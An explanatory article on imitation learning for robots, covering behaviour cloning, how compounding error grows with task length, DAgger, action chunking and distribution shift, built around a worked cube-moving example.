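# Transfer from easy tasks to harder tasks in imitation learning

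## Behaviour cloning and what makes a task harder

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers have used it to steer cars from camera images, animate game characters and teach robots to grasp and walk. Santana (2025) writes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that it is well suited to cases where expert recordings are available, a numerical score for good performance is hard to design, or trial and error would be unsafe.

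The recordings tend to show easy versions of a task because those are the cheapest to record, but the people who pay for the system mostly want it to do the hard versions. A task can be harder in quite different ways, and how well a system that learned the easy version copes with the hard one depends a good deal on how the two differ.

### How a policy learns from demonstrations

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. Here the agent is usually a robot, and the policy is usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are written θ. The notation π(a | s, θ) means the probability that the policy picks action a when the sensors record situation s.

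The expert is the source of the behaviour to copy. Often this is a person, but Santana also allows for scripted controllers and previously trained policies. A demonstration is one recorded run of the expert through the task. In teleoperation, the most common set-up, a person steers the robot with a joystick or a similar device while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's command at each step. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions from start to finish. For example, a five-second task in which a robot arm receives ten commands a second has a horizon of 50.

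Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, cuts all the demonstrations into single pairs of situation and action and throws them into one pile. A hundred demonstrations of 50 decisions make 5,000 pairs. From there on it is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the recipe: collect the demonstrations, choose a network, define a loss and train. With M pairs in the pile, the training problem is

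$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\ f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

Behaviour cloning finds the parameters that bring the policy's output f closest to the expert's action, averaged over all the recorded pairs. The loss ℓ measures how far apart the two are for one pair.

*Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that navigate among pedestrians, sets out the two usual choices for the loss ℓ. When actions vary continuously, the loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. If the expert moved the gripper 2 cm to the right, an output of 1 cm gives a loss of 1, and an output of 5 cm gives a loss of 9. When the action is a choice from a fixed list, the loss is −ln π(a | s, θ), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01,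 so it becomes very large when the policy gives the expert's choice almost no probability.

The formula doesn't refer to the task. The formal problem statement in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) lists the possible situations, the possible actions and the distribution of starting positions, but no reward. The expert's goal enters only through the recorded actions. The formula also averages over situations that the expert brought about, and treats each as independent of the one before. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine what the camera shows next, and small mistakes can lead to more mistakes, which is called compounding error.

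In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the outcome, and adjusts its policy to get higher rewards in later attempts. It can work without an expert, but it needs a way to score outcomes and usually many attempts.

### One cube, and three ways to make it harder

In this example, the easy task is for a robot arm to move one cube to a marked spot on a table. A person steers the arm through a hundred demonstrations, each with a different starting position and a different place for the spot. Each action is a small displacement of the gripper, the format that *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) uses for its simulated table. A run takes about 50 actions.

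Since the spot moves, the policy needs the goal as well as the camera image. Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024), in *EC-Diffuser*, describe this as goal-conditioned behaviour cloning. Each demonstration is labelled with what it was meant to achieve, for instance by a sentence or the last image of the run, and the policy maps the camera image and goal together to an action. The goal input matters for transfer because without it there is no way to tell the policy that the task has changed.

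Tasks of this kind are common tests in robotics, but "at the spot" has no agreed meaning. In *ManiSkill2* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks, the cube must end within 2.5 cm of the goal with the robot standing still. In the simulated pushing task in *MOTIF* (2026), the whole cube must lie inside a target area. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) counts anything within 12 cm of the goal as a success. A success rate from one of these set-ups is therefore a poor guide to the success rate in another.

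**Variant A: the same work over many more steps.** The table is unchanged, but each time the cube reaches the spot, a new one lights up, until the arm has made ten deliveries. Each delivery looks like one of the demonstrations, and the right action at each step is the one the expert would have taken there. Only the horizon changes, from about 50 steps to about 500. A policy that made no mistakes on the easy task would make none here either. A is harder only because real policies make mistakes, and a longer task leaves more chances to make them and more time for each one to do harm.

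**Variant B** has several cubes in different colours, each with its own spot. The input changes because the camera image now contains objects and arrangements that appear in no demonstration. (A policy that reads coordinates instead of images may have no input slots for the extra cubes.) Qi and colleagues calculate that n objects with m possible goals each have mⁿ goal arrangements and n! orders in which to do the work. With ten possible spots, one cube gives 10 arrangements and one order. Three cubes give 1,000 arrangements and 6 orders, and six cubes give a million arrangements and 720 orders, which is too many to demonstrate in full.

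B also adds interactions, since the arm can knock one cube while moving another or push a finished cube off its spot. Haramati and colleagues built versions of their three-cube task that increase interaction without adding cubes. In one, all the goals are next to each other; in another, the table is much smaller and a careless push sends a cube over the edge.

The basic procedure can stay the same in B. If the cubes are far enough apart, the arm can go to any cube that is out of place, move it to its spot and repeat. Haramati and colleagues restrict their theoretical result on larger numbers of objects to roughly this kind of task, where a similar procedure applies to every object. The third variant does not meet this restriction.

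In **variant C**, there is still one cube to deliver, but a second cube sits between it and the spot. In every demonstration, the expert moved the cube towards the spot when the gripper was behind the cube and the spot lay ahead. Here the arm must instead leave that cube, move the other one aside and come back. A policy that copies the expert perfectly in every recorded situation can still push one cube into the other.

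The demonstrations are consistent with the correct behaviour. But the expert never faced a blocked path, so "go towards the spot" and "go towards the spot unless something is in the way" get exactly the same loss on all 5,000 pairs. Which of the two training produces depends on the network and the training procedure. The problem is coverage, which is how often the demonstrations contain the kinds of situation that the hard task will present. Here the coverage of blocked paths is zero, and ten thousand more demonstrations on an empty table would not change that.

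Haramati and colleagues include a stricter task similar to C. Two cubes must go into a corridor wide enough for only one, so the rear cube has to go in first. The arm cannot pull a cube back out, so a policy that puts the wrong cube in first cannot recover, however precise its movements are.

Real tasks combine these changes. Ten cubes take about ten times as many decisions as one, so B normally brings A with it, and on a crowded table one cube will eventually block another, which is C. C also makes the task longer. In *Planning with affordances* (2025), the expected solution for moving an object to another place has four high-level actions, while the solution for an agent shut in by sofas and a small cube, which it has to pick up to get through, has six. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that when several changes occur together, it is difficult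 to identify what must be adapted. A policy that fails on ten cubes may have drifted off course, misread a crowded image, or followed a rule that no longer holds. The failure alone does not show which of these happened, and they need different remedies. More precise copying would help with drift but not with a wrong rule.

### Three routes to the hard task

Somebody who has a policy for one cube and wants ten delivered can do one of three things with it.

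Zero-shot transfer needs the least extra work, because the policy runs on the hard task without further training. The goal input may change to specify the new task, but the parameters stay fixed. Gao and colleagues describe this as suitable when the policy already has the required skills and only needs to select or recombine them. On that view, A and the milder forms of B are candidates, and C is a doubtful one. In a borderline case, the policy receives a demonstration of the new task as part of its input. This involves no training, but somebody still has to perform the hard task once.

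Fine-tuning continues training on demonstrations of the hard task, normally with the same loss. These can supply what the easy demonstrations lacked, such as a few dozen runs in which the expert clears a blocked path. But an expert then has to do the hard task, which starting from easy tasks was meant to avoid. So the useful measure is how many fewer hard demonstrations fine-tuning needs than training a new policy on the hard task alone.

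The copied policy can also serve as the starting point for reinforcement learning. An arm that can already deliver one cube will collect some reward, whereas an arm that starts with random motions will hardly ever bring a cube to its spot and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Gao and colleagues recommend learning from reward when outcomes are easier to judge than actions are to label. This is true of the cube task, because checking ten positions with a few measurements is easier than demonstrating ten deliveries. Reinforcement learning does require many attempts at the hard task, including failures, and a person or machine to put the cubes back each time.

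Engineers also combine the routes, for example by fine-tuning on a few hard demonstrations and then switching to training with a reward. But the routes test different things, and a policy that is useless zero-shot may still be a very good starting point for training.

### Two ways to count success

With one cube, an attempt succeeds if the cube reaches its target. With more cubes, there are two ways to measure success, and their results can differ widely. Whole-task success is the share of attempts in which every cube ends up in place. Success fraction is the share of cubes in place, averaged over attempts. Haramati and colleagues report both because whole-task success doesn't count partial progress.

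Suppose two policies each make four attempts at a three-cube task:

| | Cubes in place, attempt by attempt | Success fraction | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 9 of 12 = 75% | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| Policy 2 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 9 of 12 = 75% | 3 of 4 = 75% |

The success fraction is the same in both cases, but whole-task success differs by a factor of three, which is the largest difference possible here. Every failed attempt leaves at least one cube out of place, so with n cubes and a success fraction F, whole-task success must lie between 1 − n(1 − F), which is 25% in this example, and F, which is 75%.

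The choice of measure matters most when comparing the easy task with the hard one. Suppose a policy places each cube correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With one cube, the success fraction and whole-task success are both 90%. With ten cubes, the success fraction is still 90%, but whole-task success is 0.9^10, or about 35%, even though the policy is no worse at moving a cube. Reporting a drop from 90% to 35% would be accurate but could be mistaken for a loss of skill. Reporting only the 90% success fraction would mislead a customer who needs all ten cubes in place.

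Success fraction also depends on what counts as a part. In A, the natural parts are the ten deliveries. In C, an arm that moves the obstacle aside and then stops scores one half if clearing the path counts as a sub-goal, but zero if only delivered cubes count.

### Why the demonstrations are easy ones

The most obvious reason is the resources that real attempts use. Gao and colleagues list time, equipment, energy, calibration, discarded recordings and often human effort for supervision and for resetting the scene. All of these grow with the length and clutter of the task. For example, a slip in the ninth of ten cube deliveries can spoil the whole recording, and the operator then has to set out all ten cubes again.

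The expert's own limits can also make a task harder. Santana describes human demonstrators who overshoot turns, hesitate or move jerkily because the controls are too coarse, and these flaws end up in the data along with the skill. A person may be unable to do a hard task through a joystick even if they could do it by hand in seconds. Computer programs used as experts have different limits. An exact solver may find the best plan for a small puzzle at once but take impractically long on a large one.

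Demonstrators also avoid hard cases when they are dangerous. A failed attempt may damage an object or, as Gao and colleagues add, leave the robot unable to continue with the original plan. Few people will demonstrate how to recover a skidding car on a public road. The data are therefore likely to contain few examples of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm, which matters for whether the transfer is safe in any sense of the word.

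Keeping only successful demonstrations makes the data easier still, because runs from hard starting positions fail more often and so are removed more often. The demonstrations for the *ManiSkill2* cube task, for example, are 1,000 successful runs. This filter is sensible when the aim is to copy good behaviour, but it can bias a dataset towards easy cases even when the people who collected it tried to cover the whole task. Gao and colleagues make the same point about programs that generate new demonstrations by adapting old ones, where filtering for success biases the collection towards what was already feasible.

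## How compounding error grows with the length of a task

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University developed ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van using camera images of the road. He trained it on recordings of a person driving. Because the person drove well and kept the van in the middle of the lane, the recordings had almost no images of the road from the verge, and no examples of the steering that brings a van back. If ALVINN drifted a little to the right, the camera image stopped resembling the training images, the next steering command was likely to be worse, and the van drifted further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) traces reports of compounding error back to Pomerleau's work of 1988.

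Pomerleau generated the missing examples by computer. He shifted the recorded images sideways, as if the van had been out of position, and calculated the steering that would return it to the middle. Road geometry is simple enough for this calculation, but there is usually no such formula for a robot arm pushing cubes around a table. It then matters how much damage an uncorrected mistake does as the task gets longer.

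### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard answer in 2010. Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the van is off the road and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the cloned policy's error rate, or how often it picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits. Some situations are harder than others, so let ε_t be the error rate at step t. The average of ε_t over all T steps is ε.

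The derivation has three steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After that mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε gives no information about how it behaves there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1, and this is never more than T.
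3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up over all steps gives

$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T\cdot T\varepsilon\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

The task length T increases the total error in two ways. A longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen, and more steps afterward that the mistake can spoil.

If a policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, then ε = 0.001. For T = 20, the bound T²ε is 400 × 0.001 = 0.4, or less than half a step lost out of 20. For T = 100, it is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so a task five times as long has a possible loss 25 times as large. If the 100 decisions were independent, like labels for 100 photographs, the same error rate would produce 0.1 mistakes on average and no further harm. At T = 1,000 the bound reaches 1,000, which is every step of the task. For longer tasks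 the bound is useless, because the cost can't exceed T.

Real losses can reach this bound. Ross and Bagnell proved it with a problem that has only three situations, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes. For example, suppose an expert always goes left at a fork in the road and then drives 99 more steps without trouble. The cloned policy drives perfectly on the left-hand road but turns right at the fork one time in ten, and the right-hand road leads into a swamp with no way out. The policy's average error rate over the expert's 100 steps is 0.1/100 = 0.001. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound.

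The expected cost is somewhat lower when mistakes are spread over the whole task, because many of them come late. If a ditch runs along the whole road and the driver has a 0.001 chance of steering into it at every step, the expected cost over 100 steps is about 4.9. The expected cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, T, as long as accidents are rare.

If a wide, flat verge replaces the ditch and the policy can steer back onto the road within five steps, each mistake adds at most 5 to the total cost. The expected cost is then about 100 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.5 over 100 steps and 2.5 over 500 steps, so it grows linearly. The error rate on the expert's situations is 0.001 in the swamp, ditch and verge examples, so no test on held-out demonstrations could distinguish them.

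Some mistakes in the cube task are recoverable and others are not. An arm that approaches the cube a centimetre too far to the left can often correct itself over the next few actions, but an arm that pushes the cube off the table cannot retrieve it.

### DAgger

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published an algorithm that collects the examples ALVINN's driver never gave. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it works in rounds:

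1. Train a first policy by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations.
2. Let this policy control the robot and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the old ones, retrain on the whole pile and return to step 2.

In the van, this would mean the network drives while a person turns a disconnected steering wheel. When the network steers toward the verge, the van goes there, and the computer records how the person would have steered back.

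The bound improves because ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, including those after a mistake. The derivation therefore no longer needs a worst-case assumption about every step after the first mistake. Let μ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Each step then adds at most με, so the total over T steps is at most μTε. With μ = 5 and ε = 0.001, that gives 0.5 for 100 steps and 2.5 for 500.

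The linear growth depends on μ, which Foster and colleagues call the recoverability parameter. In the swamp example, not even the expert can get out, so μ is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. DAgger teaches a policy to recover where recovery is possible. It also takes several rounds to reduce ε in the situations the policy itself reaches, which are more varied than the expert's.

DAgger requires much more from the expert than behaviour cloning does. The expert must stay available throughout training and judge actions one at a time without feeling their effect, which people find awkward. A half-trained policy also has to run on a real machine. A computer program that solves the task can provide these judgements throughout training if it is fast enough. For people, a common variant called human-gated DAgger is easier, because the person watches and takes control only when something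 goes wrong. Both versions, like fine-tuning, require the expert to work on the hard task, which is a drawback for transfer from easy tasks.

### Conditions under which length stops mattering

Foster and colleagues asked whether plain behaviour cloning really needs this help. They proved that if the expert's actions involve no randomness, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

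$$8R\cdot\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the largest total reward possible in a run. T doesn't appear in the guarantee, so if the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, then R = 1 and the guarantee is the same for 50 steps as for 5,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does.

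The proof deals separately with the two places where T entered the old bound. The first was in converting an error rate of ε per step into the share of runs that contain a mistake, which can be as high as Tε. Foster and colleagues bound this share directly. Two runs that start alike, one by the expert and one by the policy, are identical until the first disagreement, so the share of runs with any disagreement is the same whichever is in control. The proof therefore doesn't need to consider what happens in unfamiliar situations.

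The logarithmic loss keeps the share of spoiled runs small. The probability that a policy reproduces a whole demonstration is the product of its probabilities for the individual actions, so summing −ln π over the steps gives −ln of that product. Training with this loss therefore fits the policy to complete runs. With n complete runs to learn from, the share of spoiled runs is on the order of 1/n, however long each run is.

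The second T was the price of a spoiled run, and R now accounts for that.

The result needs several conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues show that if it merely counts wrong actions, the quadratic dependence can return.
- The network is able to represent the expert's policy exactly. They have a version for networks that can't, but they leave a full study of that case open.
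- The same network acts at every step, so longer tasks don't mean more parameters to learn. With a separate policy for each step and a reward at each step, the quadratic growth comes back, and DAgger can again do better.
- The expert acts without randomness. For a randomising expert and a reward at each step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of T even if the other conditions hold.

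The two bounds are compatible because they hold different quantities constant. The T²ε bound holds the error rate per step constant as the task gets longer. The newer bound holds the number of complete demonstrations constant, but each demonstration gets longer with the task, so the training data grow too.

Foster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one expert to control a simulated walking figure and another to play the Atari game *BeamRider*, and varied the number of steps in each run. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert did not depend on the length of the run for the walker, and it shrank slightly as runs got longer in *BeamRider*. This is good evidence that a long task doesn't by itself ruin behaviour cloning, but weaker evidence about transfer, because in both experiments the policy learned from demonstrations as long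 as the runs it was tested on.

They also proved that, under the conditions above and with a reward at each step, no algorithm can beat linear growth on every problem, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. They still expect corrections to help in practice because of factors outside the theory, such as a network that can't represent the expert exactly.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

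The horizon-free argument counts the runs in which the policy never disagrees with the expert. This works for discrete actions, such as moves in a board game or words in a sentence, but Zhang and colleagues object to applying it to continuous control, where practically every run contains a disagreement at the first step. If the expert moved a robot's gripper 1.00 cm, for example, the policy will output 1.02 or 0.99. For such tasks it is more useful to ask whether a small error stays small.

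Compounding error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the gripper is a distance d from where the expert would have been, and this offset carries over in full to the next step. Suppose the policy also reacts to the offset with an action that is wrong by another d in the same direction, plus a fresh error e. The new offset is 2d + e. Starting from zero, the offset after k steps is (2ᵏ − 1)e. If e is a hundredth of a millimetre, the offset is about 1 cm after 10 steps and over 10 m after 20, though a real arm would hit something before then. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of doubling can happen even if the policy's average error in the expert's own situations is tiny and neither the policy nor the physics has any sudden jumps.

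In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie showed how hard it is to avoid compounding error. Their result depends on stability. A system is open-loop stable if the effect of a wrong command fades by itself, so that two copies of the system that start in slightly different states and receive the same commands end up in nearly the same state. A gripper that receives target positions is roughly stable, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling it towards the target. A broom balanced on a hand is unstable and falls unless somebody keeps correcting it.

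Zhang and colleagues restate the result in two parts. The first covers systems that are open-loop stable and that the expert also controls stably. Any learning algorithm that produces a smooth policy acting on the current situation alone will, on at least one problem in the family, make errors that grow exponentially with T. (If the policy acts randomly, the result requires the amount of randomness to be the same everywhere.) The second part covers systems that are unstable without the expert's corrections. For these, every algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations has exponentially growing errors on some problem, whatever kind of policy it produces.

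Both parts describe the worst case in a family of problems. Error grows more slowly in many real tasks, and in Foster and colleagues' experiment with a simulated walker, which has continuous actions, it didn't grow with task length. But a low error on held-out demonstrations isn't enough to tell which kind of task one has.

### Chunking and noise

Zhang and colleagues looked for changes to the training that escape these results, and found one for each part.

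The first is action chunking, in which the policy outputs the next several actions at once and the robot carries them out without using new camera images in between. Most recent robot policies do this. In the doubling example, the damage came from the policy reacting wrongly to its own offset. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to the offset, which shrinks if the system is open-loop stable. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the summed squared distance from the expert's run is at most a constant, independent of T, times the policy's error on the demonstrations. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability.

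The theorem's guarantee applies only if the robot executes the chunk, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts ten actions, carries out one and then predicts again. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, success rose sharply when the robot executed somewhat longer chunks, while the number of actions it predicted mattered less. Executing longer chunks severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that is not open-loop stable.

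Their other method works for unstable systems and changes how the demonstrations are collected. While the expert acts, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before the robot carries it out, but records the command the expert actually gave. The disturbances keep pushing the robot slightly off course, so the recordings include the corrections that ALVINN's driver never had to make. The disturbances also grow most in the directions in which the policy's own errors would grow most, which is where examples are most useful. Under this method, the squared distance grows at most linearly with T. The proof assumes that the expert keeps the system stable and that the physics and policies are smooth. In the theorem, half of the demonstrations stay undisturbed, because otherwise the policy learns too little about the path it should normally follow.

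On HalfCheetah, disturbing the expert's commands while recording the intended ones worked about as well as DAgger, and it allowed all the data to be collected in one go, without an expert watching the learner. Recording the disturbed commands instead ruined the policy. Zhang and colleagues add that random disturbances may be unwelcome in very delicate manipulation.

Neither action chunking nor adding noise to the demonstrations contradicts the exponential result. The first part of that result covers only policies that act on the current situation, and a chunked policy acts partly on an old one. The second part covers only ordinary demonstrations, without added noise.

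| Result | Growth with T | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell, behaviour cloning | At most T² | Fixed error rate per step on the expert's situations |
| DAgger | At most μT | Low error rate on the policy's own situations; μ small if mistakes are recoverable |
| Foster and colleagues, behaviour cloning | None for one final reward, T for a reward at each step | Exact matching possible, logarithmic loss, one network for all steps, expert without randomness, full-length demonstrations |
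| Simchowitz and colleagues, lower bound | Exponential on the worst problems | Continuous actions; either a smooth policy acting on the current situation alone, or an unstable system and ordinary demonstrations |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | None | Continuous actions, open-loop stable system, long enough chunks |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise | At most T | Continuous actions, smooth system, expert who keeps it stable |

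### Does chunking work by limiting compounding error?

Chunking can provably stop compounding error, but that may not be why it works on real robots. Roboticists usually say it works because chunks shorten the task, since a run of 500 actions in chunks of ten has only 50 decisions. Two studies from 2026 tested this explanation, and both found it at best incomplete.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, suspected a different explanation: human demonstrators act partly from memory. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, a person opening a drawer reaches the handle, pauses for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The camera image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that receives only the latest image or two has no record of how long the pause has lasted. It may pull too early or keep waiting. A chunk that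 contains the whole pause and the pull avoids this problem.

To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues compared human demonstrators with memoryless scripts, which choose actions using only information the policy also observes. They trained policies on four simulated tasks and varied how many predicted actions the robot executed before observing again, from 1 to 15. Success was highest at an intermediate number on every task with human demonstrations, but at or near 1 with the scripts. When they added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script for a furniture assembly task, executing more actions between observations became advantageous again.

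Zeng and colleagues used expert corrections as a more direct test, again on the furniture task. If chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error, then a policy that has learned to correct its mistakes should no longer need them, and corrections should help most when the robot takes a new observation after every action. They ran three rounds of human-gated DAgger on policies trained with 200 demonstrations, for each combination of five chunk lengths and both kinds of scripted expert. In each round, a person marked where each of 50 failed runs had started to go wrong. The simulator returned to that moment, the script finished the task from there, and 40 of these corrections went into the training data. The same person marked all 1,500 failed runs.

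The best chunk length became slightly shorter for policies trained on the memoryless script and did not noticeably change for those trained on the script with pauses and repetitions. The corrections fixed ordinary slips such as missed insertions, but they did not stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the table leg without ever inserting it. Zeng and colleagues point out that the corrections contained the same hesitations as the original data.

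With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless script, however, the best policy executed four actions at a time. Chunks no longer had an advantage at 200 demonstrations and above, so compounding error did affect the result when data were scarce. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is one reason Zhang and colleagues, who used 50 or 100 demonstrations on the tool-hanging task, found chunks helpful even with a memoryless expert.

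If the problem is missing memory, a policy with more memory should not need chunking. On the furniture task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, policies that saw the last 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy that saw two images executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. The same pattern appeared on two real tasks, but with only 20 trials per setting. In one, tipping a single pill out of a bottle, the best short-memory policy succeeded 75% of the time and the best long-memory policy 90%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely.

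Lazzati and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion by testing policies that choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it can't benefit from a shorter task. The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated household tasks from the Libero collection and on the tool-hanging task.

| | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed |
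|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On the Libero tasks, the delay alone brings nearly all of the benefit, or more than all of it. On tool hanging, it brings about half, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like averaging over several models.

Their theory explains why using an older observation would reduce compounding error. The robot has drifted less early in a run, so an older observation is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. If the physics is smooth and the policy can predict the expert's actions k steps ahead, the factor 2ᵀ becomes (k + 1)^(T/k) for both chunks and delays. With T = 20 and k = 10, the factor falls from about a million to 121.

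The two studies differ on how much the demonstrator's memory matters. Across the 90 tasks of Libero-90, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much the demonstrator seemed to rely on memory and how much chunks helped. Chunks helped a lot on several tasks where the current image was enough to predict the demonstrator's actions. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, well within the range where Zeng and colleagues also saw compounding error. Nobody has run both tests on the same tasks with the same number of demonstrations. The correction experiment covers a single simulated task, so it is too early to say that memory is the main reason chunking helps in general.

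### Ten deliveries instead of one

In variant A of the cube example, a policy that learned from single deliveries of about 50 steps must make ten in a row, which takes about 500 steps. With ε = 0.001, the quadratic bound on steps lost rises from 2.5 to 250, or from 5% of the task to 50%.

The horizon-free theorem doesn't directly rescue variant A, because it assumes demonstrations as long as the run, and here they are a tenth of the length. It does apply to each delivery separately, as long as the delivery starts from a situation like the start of a demonstration and the theorem's other conditions hold. The chances of failure then add up, and the risk for ten deliveries is at most ten times the risk for one. Whether each delivery gets such a start is the crucial point, and it depends on what a mistake leaves behind. Take a policy that delivers 95% of cubes from the demonstrated starting positions,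 and three ways in which the run could continue:

| | Success fraction | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| Every delivery starts afresh, whatever happened before | 95% | 60% |
| The first failure ends the run | 76% | 60% |
| Each delivery leaves the arm a little further from the demonstrated positions, and the chance of success falls by 5 points each time | 72.5% | 3% |

In the first two cases, whole-task success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which follows from the success rate on single deliveries. It can't be predicted in the third case, because the easy demonstrations contain no information about how quickly success falls. (The 5 points are an invented figure.) In the third case, the policy's own drift also starts to create situations that the easy task never contained.

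Comparing the success rate on the tenth delivery, among runs that reach it, with the success rate on the first distinguishes the third case from the other two. If the rates are equal, errors are not building up from one delivery to the next, and making single deliveries more reliable will help most. If the rate on the tenth is much lower, the policy needs examples of late deliveries, from DAgger or from a few longer demonstrations.

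The Libero results suggest that choosing actions in chunks rather than one at a time can matter a great deal on longer tasks. The ten tasks of Libero-10 are longer than most of those in Libero-90. The policy that chose one action at a time scored 19.8% on Libero-10 and 68.9% on Libero-90, while chunked policies did about equally well on both. The tasks differ in more than length, however. Every policy had also seen demonstrations of the long tasks, so this isn't a test of transfer.

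Chunking is of limited help with the cubes because the stability condition holds for the arm but not for the cube it pushes. A controller pulls the arm back to its target position, but nothing pulls back a cube that has slid 2 cm too far. The policy has to observe the cube to correct this error, and long chunks delay that observation.

The simplest precaution is to use a fixed program, with no learning, to return the arm to one of the demonstrations' starting positions after each delivery. This takes a few seconds per cube and stops the arm's drift from carrying over to the next one, but it can't recover a cube that has fallen on the floor.

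## Distribution shift from the policy itself and from the new task

Distribution shift means that a policy encounters a different mix of situations in use than in training. The policy's own drift can cause it, and so can a new task, such as one with a second cube on the table from the beginning. A remedy for one cause can leave the other problem unsolved. For example, returning the arm to a familiar position prevents some of the situations that drift would create, but it does nothing about the second cube.

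### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by whether the correct answers change. In covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), the situations change but the correct action in each one stays the same. Steering back was always the correct action for a van that has drifted onto the verge, even though no recording showed it.

In concept shift, the correct action for the same observation changes. Suppose a policy learned to drive in France and now drives in Britain. On an empty country lane, the camera image may look the same, but the car should be on the left instead of the right. Copying the French driver more accurately makes the policy more likely to drive on the wrong side.

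The shift that a policy causes is nearly always covariate shift. The policy's mistakes change which situations come up, but the correct action in each situation stays the same because the task is the same. Exceptions arise when the observation leaves out something the expert used, such as how long a pause has already lasted.

The new task can cause covariate shift or concept shift. Extra cubes on the table are covariate shift if the arm should still handle each cube as before. The blocked path in variant C changes the correct action from pushing the cube to clearing the way, but it is also covariate shift, because the image changes too and an expert who had met a blocked path during the easy demonstrations would also have cleared it. If the camera couldn't see the obstacle, this would be concept shift.

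Concept shift is therefore often a sign of a missing input. A policy that drives in both countries needs the country as an input. Adding it turns the concept shift into covariate shift, but no demonstration contains the input value "Britain".

Many papers on imitation learning use "covariate shift" to mean only the shift that the policy itself causes. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026), for example, defines it by the compounding errors it leads to. A claim that a method solves covariate shift may therefore not apply to the shift that comes from a new task.

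### What expert corrections on the easy task can fix

DAgger addresses policy-induced shift by having an expert label the situations the policy reaches. On the one-cube table, these would include the gripper on the wrong side of the cube, or a cube that has slid past its spot. But after a hundred rounds, every image would still contain one cube, so the policy would be very good at recovering from its mistakes on the easy task but would have learned nothing about a crowded table.

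If the hard task involves concept shift, corrections on the easy task can do harm, because the expert keeps confirming the action that is correct only on the easy task. Corrections on the hard task would help with both kinds of shift, but they require someone to supervise the hard task.

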